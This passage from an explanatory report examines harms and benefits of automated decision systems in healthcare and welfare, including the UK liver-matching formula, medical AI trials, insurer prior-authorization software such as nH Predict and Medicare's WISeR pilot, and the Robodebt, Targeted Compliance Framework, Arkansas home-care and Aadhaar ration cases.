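| Expected years gained over a whole lifetime | 30 | 12 |

The UK's liver-matching formula can favour an older patient over a younger one because it ignores survival beyond five years. The younger patient's better prospects without a transplant lower their score, while most of the years they would gain from one don't count. Narayanan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this five-year limit is the root of the problem.

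Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the scores using synthetic data and records from the Edinburgh transplant unit. They found that the formula favours older patients over younger ones with similarly severe disease. They also report the best evidence for the scheme. After it began, more livers went to older patients, death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting.

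The score may have reduced deaths on the waiting list, but a young patient could still die because of how it measures benefit. A longer time limit would help younger patients, but it would require predictions far into the future, and more older patients would miss out. The software can be working as intended in either case, so the dispute is mainly about whether to prioritise patients who will die soonest or those who would gain the most years.

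### Deaths from not using AI

Nobody files a device report when a patient dies because their hospital lacked software that could have saved them. Rejecting a system because it sometimes kills people could therefore lead to more deaths than using it.

Automated insulin delivery is a good example of software that treats patients. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a pump they controlled themselves, guided by a glucose sensor. The share of time spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis because of a pump failure. The trial was too small and short to measure deaths.

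A Swedish trial also provides good evidence on AI in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

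The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it did not show that AI-supported screening saves lives. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are often aggressive, so a clear reduction would suggest fewer deaths later. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. After allowing for group size, the rate was 12% lower in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

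Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so most of the additional cancers probably had undetected counterparts in the standard group. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may have cancers that the next screening would have caught in time or that would never have harmed them. It will take years of follow-up to find out.

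In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues report a trial of software with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. The software used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of dying, and it alerted doctors to those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group whose doctors received alerts, compared with 4.3% in the control group. High-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts, which may explain the difference. The confidence interval for the relative reduction in the death rate ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. But if the estimate is roughly right and applies elsewhere, a hospital without the software could have about 70 avoidable deaths for every 10,000 similar patients it treats.

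## Automated refusal of health insurance cover

American doctors often need a health insurer's approval before treating a patient, a system called prior authorization. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that the policy doesn't cover or the patient doesn't need.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people, comes in two forms. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly and has rarely required prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money, require it far more often. In 2023 they made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member, compared with 0.01 per person in traditional Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). The overview also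 cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of health insurers were using AI for these decisions or planned to within three years.

### From a refusal to an injury

After a refusal, care may start late or end early, the family may pay for it, or the patient may go without.

The best-known lawsuit over such software, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, contains examples of all four. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, and the families of members who had died, sued over post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that patients need after a hospital stay. Their accounts come from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and no court has yet tested them.

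After Darlene Buckner's triple bypass operation in November 2023, UnitedHealth refused to authorise a stay in a rehabilitation or nursing facility, and she went home. Her appeal succeeded the next day, but because she had already left the hospital she needed a new referral, and she didn't enter a nursing facility until four days after that. She developed complications and was back in hospital the following week.

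Carol Clemens went home about two weeks before the date her doctor had set, because UnitedHealth had stopped paying for her nursing facility. She fell three days later, and soon afterwards doctors found a severe brain bleed. The complaint says she couldn't walk without help when she left, although an independent reviewer had upheld the refusal.

Gene Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. When UnitedHealth ended his cover in July 2022, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him in a nursing facility. Glennette Kell paid about $10,000 after a refusal in 2023. When her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again after another operation, she went home instead because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. Statistics on refusals don't include decisions like hers, because no request was made.

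Several of the patients died, but this doesn't prove that the refusals killed them. Lokken stayed in the same facility until he died in July 2023, so the refusal cost his family a great deal of money but apparently didn't take away his care. A refusal is more likely to have contributed to Jackie Martin's death, because he died three days after going home following one. But frail people who have just left hospital are at high risk of dying wherever they are. To apply the but-for test, a court would need to know what he died of and whether nurses in a facility could have prevented his death. Studies of death rates after people lose their insurance can't answer those questions for an individual patient.

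### How nH Predict allegedly works

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth based its refusals on nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. By the plaintiffs' account, the process runs as follows:

1. The program takes the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.
2. It compares them with those of similar patients in a database of six million.
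3. It estimates how much care the patient needs and sets a target discharge date.
4. UnitedHealth stops paying at about that date, or refuses the stay altogether if the program predicts that the patient needs none.

An estimate like this can be accurate on average and still be wrong for many patients. Suppose half of similar patients are ready to leave within 17 days and the other half need longer. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off half of them too soon. The estimate could also be too low if insurers had cut short some of the earlier stays in the database, because the program would treat those stays as evidence of how much care people need.

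So a lot depends on how freely staff can depart from the estimate. The plaintiffs allege that staff could hardly do so, because managers told them to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined or fired those who didn't. Wendell Potter, a former executive at the insurer Cigna who now campaigns against industry practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the 1% target appeared in naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

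One per cent of 17 days is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for a doctor's judgement. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could let some stay longer if others left early.

The plaintiffs also allege that staff refused to show patients and doctors the program's reports, saying they were proprietary. A patient who can't see the report can still argue that they need more care, but can't point out errors in it, such as the wrong living situation.

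### UnitedHealth's denials and the courts' rulings

UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the company denied any use of nH Predict. In later, narrower arguments, the company told the court that it had not used the program before July 2019 and objected to the "faulty premise" that the program makes coverage decisions.

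In the February 2025 opinion, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Federal Medicare law blocked the other five. UnitedHealth's policy documents state that clinical staff and physicians decide what it covers, so the surviving claims depend on whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any refusal was medically wrong or caused a death.

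Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. They had alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level so that nobody finished the process. In Kell's case, the second refusal allegedly came the day before the reviewer overturned the first. At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the opinion is not a finding that any of this happened.

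In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed, used and oversaw nH Predict, though not the source code or the data. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left for later the main question of whether the program makes coverage decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the overall rate doesn't show how much of the increase came from the program.

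The court accepted one of the company's factual points, that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Some of the refusals in the complaint concern such places. In 2023, for example, UnitedHealth stopped paying for one plaintiff, Frank Perry, to stay at a rehabilitation institute, and the program may have played no part in that decision.

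The case is still some way from trial. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. According to an earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), those experts are to help the court decide whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is another scheduling order, from 18 September.

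Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and faces a similar lawsuit. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. The surviving claims mostly concern whether the contract allows Humana to use AI in reviewing insurance claims, rather than whether Medicare's rules entitled the patients to the care, according to Mealey's' *Judge* (2025). Humana filed its answer in September 2025, and the most recent filing on Georgetown Law's list is a scheduling order from July 2026. Neither court has found that software wrongly refused anyone care.

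### The "90% error rate"

The complaint against UnitedHealth says that the company knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and news reports have often repeated the figure. It doesn't come from a test of the program. It is the plaintiffs' estimate of how many refusals are reversed among those that patients appeal. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Applied to 100,000 refusals, these figures give

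appealed: 100,000 × 0.002 = 200

reversed: 200 × 0.90 = 180

never appealed: 100,000 − 200 = 99,800.

Even if every reversal corrects an error, we know of only 180 errors and 20 correct refusals. Nobody has judged whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if they all were, to 99.98%, if none were.

Patients are more likely to appeal when their case is strong and their doctor is willing to help, so the 200 appeals are not a good guide to the other refusals. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 refusals are wrong, and that patients appeal 180 of those and 20 of the 90,000 correct ones. If the reviewers get every case right, 90% of appeals will succeed even though only 10% of the refusals were wrong.

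Some of the patients with the strongest cases never appeal because they are too ill or confused, or die first, which lowers the reversal rate. The reversal rate probably still overstates the error rate, because patients have little reason to appeal a refusal that their own doctor thinks is fair.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, either. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company chose not to contest the appeal.

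The complaint took the 0.2% figure from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Medicare Advantage members appeal much more often. Potter reports that their insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. In 2024 the success rate was 81%, according to Undark (2026).

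| Per 100,000 refusals | Complaint's figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appealed | 200 | about 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | more than 9,600 |
| Upheld | 20 | fewer than 2,400 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | about 88,000 |

The national figures are much better evidence than the complaint's, but 88% of refusals remain unjudged. The figures also cover all insurers and treatments, and refusals recommended by people as well as by software, so they can't show how often nH Predict is wrong.

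A better way to measure errors is to check refusals whether or not anyone appealed. A 2022 report by the health department's inspector general found that 13% of refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. This is far below 90%, but if the same share applied to the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, about 416,000 of them would have been wrong. Nobody knows how many of the patients affected were ill enough for a wrong refusal to endanger them.

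### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna is defending a lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks whether Cigna covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. According to Potter's description of the complaint, PxDx let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

At that speed a doctor could sign 3,600 refusals an hour, with no time to open any medical records. This might do little damage when a policy never covers a test, but it is a problem for a patient with an unusual reason for needing one, because the reason will be in the record and not in the billing code. If the allegation is true, it also shows why a law requiring a clinician to make the decision may achieve little by itself.

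The link to injury is less direct than with nH Predict, because doctors usually send a claim after treating the patient. A refusal therefore leaves the patient with a bill rather than an untreated illness, though a large bill could still put someone off going back to the doctor.

Lawsuits and complaints about medical AI in the United States seem to involve insurers and state agencies more often than doctors. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) collected 31 legal cases and reported harms. Of the 23 that affected decisions about treatment, 20 came from tools used by somebody other than the patient's doctors. The count is rough, partly because the UnitedHealth case and one of the Cigna cases each appear twice. The paper also found that, after complaints, organisations had withdrawn most of the poorly performing tools built for doctors, whereas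 patients had to go to court over the insurers' tools. That makes sense, since a doctor can see bad advice and ignore it, but a patient may not know the insurer's software exists.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

On 1 January 2026, traditional Medicare began its own experiment with AI and prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where 6.4 million people have Medicare. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

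The pilot applies to 13 services, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). They include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, some spine and knee operations, incontinence devices, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose them because it considers them prone to fraud or often of little value, and because none is an emergency treatment.

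A technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the safeguards. AI may support the review, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. If Medicare then refuses the claim, the usual appeals process applies.

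The most controversial feature is how CMS pays the companies. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they turn down a request, so they have a reason to refuse. CMS tries to offset this by paying companies less if they do badly on quality measures and by withholding the payment for any refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. How well withholding payment works depends on how many people appeal. If patients appealed 12% of refusals and won 80% of those appeals, roughly as in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for about 90% of its refusals, including any wrong ones that nobody challenged.

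The government argues that the pilot protects patients as well as money. An unnecessary spinal operation exposes a patient to the risks of infection and anaesthesia for no benefit, so a correct refusal can prevent an injury. Unnecessary care also seems to be common. Traditional Medicare pays for each service separately, and Yaver (2026), a critic of the pilot, acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that this can encourage doctors to order more. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending.

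The first months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Lena Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that they show widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients. A second batch, released in October, contains letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, gives the details:

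| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

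Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Most of these problems are administrative failures that could have happened without AI. The exception may be the pattern of refusals in Washington, but the letter doesn't show whether software or clinicians produced it.

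For patients, the main effect so far seems to be longer waits. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The hospitals had their own reasons to dislike the paperwork, but accounts from other states are similar. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to have injections for his back pain. In February he arrived to find that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that some approvals that used to take a day now take weeks, leaving patients in sometimes unbearable pain.

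None of this shows that WISeR has killed anyone. Hanson points out that the CMS letters contain no information on what happened to individual patients or whether any lost care they needed. Most of the services relieve pain or disability, so a delay is more likely to cause weeks of suffering than a death. Chronic wounds are perhaps the most worrying exception, because they can become infected while a patient waits.

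CMS should eventually be able to measure the pilot's effect on health. It chose the six states so that it could compare each with other states in the same claims-processing region that are not in the pilot. If it tracks complications, hospital admissions and deaths as well as spending, the comparison could show whether the operations the pilot prevented would have done more harm than the delays it caused.

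The WISeR pilot may not last that long. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding, though in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. The spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026.

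## Automated decisions on welfare benefits

Benefit decisions can injure people in three main ways. The first is by taking away money, which may leave a claimant without food, heating, housing or medicine. The second is by cutting the hours of a worker whom a programme pays to help a disabled or elderly person at home. That person then spends longer alone and may be unable to eat, wash or get to the toilet. The third is by causing distress. A letter demanding thousands of dollars, or accusing someone of fraud, can make them ill before they have paid anything back.

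A single decision, such as issuing a false debt, can do harm in more than one of these ways. The type of harm affects how much an agency can put right, because back pay can replace lost money but not a month of missed care.

### Why governments automate

Governments have good reasons to automate decisions on benefits. A program can approve a simple claim in minutes, which saves the agency money and helps claimants who have run out of food. It also applies the same rule to identical claims, which two officers may treat differently.

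Agencies also automate to detect fraud, because comparing their records with tax data can reveal income that claimants didn't declare. The New Daily (2023) reports that catching fraud was the Australian government's stated aim when it launched Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, in 2015. An official inquiry later concluded that fraud in Australia's welfare system was tiny, while the British government estimates that it loses several billion pounds a year to benefit fraud.

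Data matching can also find people who are missing out on benefits. American states compare school rolls with lists of families who receive food assistance, and children who appear in both get free school meals without applying. If the match is wrong, a child who doesn't qualify gets free meals, which does far less damage than wrongly stopping someone's payments.

### How Robodebt created false debts

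Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on it in July 2023. According to the commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the scheme worked like this:

1. The department obtained people's earnings, as reported by their employers, from the tax office.
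2. Software compared these with the earnings that people had declared while on benefit.
3. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly across the period.
5. If the average was above the amount a claimant could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the excess benefit as a debt.

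The fourth step fails for people whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing while on benefit. The software divides her A$26,000 for the year by 26 and records earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was out of work.

The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules. The table uses a simplified, invented rule, under which the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

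| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The woman declared her income correctly and received what she was entitled to, but over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$6,435.

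The yearly total in this example is right, and only the timing is wrong. If the employer had reported the dates she worked, the software could have averaged her pay over those months alone and found no debt. But employers could report the whole tax year instead. Even with the right dates, averaging would misstate the income of someone whose shifts changed from week to week.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay all year, but few of them claim unemployment benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year start and end at different times.

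### The scale of the scheme

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

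The department had evidence that many of the debts would be wrong. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people responded. The commission concluded that at the same response rate, 60% of the full scheme's planned reviews, or about 520,000, would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. A class action settlement distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers running the new settlement expect to pay fixed sums by March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will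 wait until at least mid-2028. The two settlements total about a third of the A$1.7 billion the government had expected to save over five years from the wider package of measures.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Robodebt required people to disprove debts that the department had not established. They might need payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had told claimants to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had received benefits. The department had the legal power to get the records from employers itself.

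Many people never had a real chance to respond. The department wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. Like Michigan's unemployment agency, it then counted their failure to reply against them. Others confirmed their yearly earnings online because the figure was correct, but nobody warned them that the department would use their answer to calculate a debt.

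Officials deliberately made it hard to get help. They left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told staff to send callers back to the website. A whistleblower also alleged that staff could not check the software's results against evidence claimants had already supplied.

Debt collection was also largely automatic. If a current claimant didn't arrange repayments within 28 days, the department began deducting money from their benefit. It could also order that former claimants' tax refunds be taken, and software generated most of these orders. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some people felt pressure to borrow or draw on their pension savings early. A false debt could therefore leave a person short of money for food even if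 they had coped with the shock of the letter. The commission also found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", and it knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

### What the Royal Commission found

The scheme was illegal as well as inaccurate. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials told ministers that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. Officials concealed the legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme.

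The department also rushed out the online system without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens with claimants. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. Fixing these ordinary software errors would not have made averaging accurate.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from automation. Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. In the 2015 pilot, staff handled the cases manually but still raised debts from the tax data when nobody replied. The false debts therefore came from the rule, but automation let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the employees who might have noticed that a claimant had been out of work for half the year. The commission called the removal of the human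 element "a key factor in the harm it did".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed that an official body audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have stopped Robodebt early, because anyone who understood casual work could have spotted the problem with averaging income.

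### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's next major failure involved software that kept applying an outdated law. Unemployed Australians usually have to look for work and attend appointments to receive benefits. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so, with penalties escalating to cancellation of their payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and the benefits agency Services Australia imposes the penalties.

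Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they had repeatedly broken the rules without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" in the law to "may". Staff now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling their payment was appropriate. For example, they might decide against it if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

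Nobody changed the software, and employees still considered only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If an employee recorded no reasonable excuse, the system immediately cancelled the payment. It unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

So a human reviewed each case but answered only one of the two questions the law required. An outside observer could easily have mistaken this for proper human control.

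The mistake began because DEWR's policy team thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it intended no change to existing processes, and there is no record that Services Australia raised the matter again.

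Quality checks missed the error because DEWR tested its software against the department's own business rules rather than against the law. The software followed those rules, so this is another case of software working as specified when the specification was wrong.

DEWR was also slow to act. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers.

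Each person whose payments were cancelled lost at least four weeks' income and had to reapply to restart them. Most had little to fall back on, since the benefit was already below the poverty line. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or an illness that needed frequent treatment. Indigenous Australians made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. These figures show that the cancellations affected people who were already at risk, but not how many became ill as a result.

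### Later errors and compensation

By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 of the 964 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR initially compensated only those it believed would have kept their payments if staff had applied the law properly. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman judged this unfair because it made claimants find old evidence to remedy the government's mistake.

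The problem extended beyond the 964 cases. When the agency suspends a payment, the person has four weeks to get back in touch before the agency can cancel it. An IT fault caused the system to cancel payments too early. People affected between December 2020 and December 2025 can claim compensation, according to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. So can people who lost their benefit for refusing or leaving a job if staff may not have used proper discretion.

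Economic Justice Australia, a group of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally, according to a joint statement published by The Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. The figure is more than 300 times the Ombudsman's, mainly because it seems to cover many more kinds of cancellation. Economic Justice Australia campaigns against the framework, and the government has not published a comparable total.

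The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system in 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound, but much of the framework kept running. The ACOSS (2025) statement on the Ombudsman's second report reported 1 million payment suspensions in a year. A suspension is less severe than a cancellation because the person is back-paid once they comply, but until then they may have no money for rent or food.

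The government restarted two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks. DEWR expects the remaining parts to resume in early 2027. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would wait for new safeguards and that the government had promised human involvement in key parts of the process. But a set of digital protections that parliament required in 2022 was still a draft when the cancellations restarted.

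### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

In Arkansas, an algorithm reduced the help that some disabled people received at home. The state's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care workers so that people can avoid moving into nursing homes. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their own judgement to recommend how many hours of care they should get. The state replaced that judgement with a formula because it worried that different nurses would treat similar people differently.

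Nurses still visited, but now they asked a long list of standard questions. The software used about 60 of the answers, including the person's medical conditions and whether they could eat or move without help, to place the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of care hours. A nurse who thought that was too few could not simply add more.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The algorithm put her in a group that received 32, although her condition had not improved.

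Because the groups are fixed, two people with nearly identical needs can fall on either side of a boundary, and one changed answer can move somebody into a group with far fewer hours. Answers can also be accurate but misleading. Colin Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge describes an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the program also contained errors. It had not handled diabetes properly, and a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Most of them had little chance of discovering this themselves, because the notices didn't explain how the state had calculated their hours.

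Even without software errors, the program might have left people without enough care. The method was designed to rank people by how much help they typically use, so that a state can divide its budget consistently. It can't determine how many hours of care a particular person needs to be safe. Some people gained hours under the new system, which supports the state's claim that the old one had been uneven, but a consistent allocation can still give a person too little care.

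Cuts to home care can lead directly to physical injury. If a person can't turn over in bed and nobody comes to move them, they may develop pressure sores, which can become infected. Others fall while trying to reach the toilet alone, or miss meals and medicine. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system after hearing evidence that people had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and become sicker because of the cuts. This evidence of physical harm is stronger than the evidence for most benefit algorithms, but it doesn't establish that anyone died.

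In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the method because the state had not given the public proper notice. The method was later replaced. The ruling was about procedure, so it didn't settle how much care the state should have provided.

### India's biometric ration checks

India distributes subsidised or free grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. Many shops check customers' identities with Aadhaar, a national system that links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and irises. The aim is to stop shopkeepers from recording sales to people who don't exist and selling the grain elsewhere.

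The check succeeds only if the shop's machine has power and a connection, the central server responds, and the fingerprint matches. If each of these four things worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, only about 89% of visits would succeed. Most families could try again another day, though they might lose a day's wages. The danger is greater for people whose check fails every time, such as elderly labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. Staff can make exceptions, but only if the shopkeeper knows the procedure and is willing to use it.

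The best evidence on wrongful exclusion comes from the state of Jharkhand. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the checks in randomly chosen areas first and in others later. The areas had about 15 million beneficiaries in total. Because the choice was random, later differences between the areas were probably due to the checks.

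The checks did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. For most households, they made little difference to the grain received but made collecting it slightly more costly. The value of food received fell by about 10% on average among the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand. This average could mean that each of these households got slightly less or that one in ten got nothing, and the second would be much more dangerous.

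In 2017 the state began using the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced deliveries accordingly. Much less grain then went missing, but beneficiaries also received less. If a shopkeeper had already sold the missing grain, the smaller delivery left less for the shop's customers.

Activists have connected these problems with deaths. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in September 2017 after her family went months without rations. Officials had cancelled the family's card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi starved, but the state government blamed malaria. In 2018, the economist Reetika Khera and the activist Siraj Dutta listed 42 reported hunger deaths since 2017 and linked 25 of them to problems with Aadhaar.

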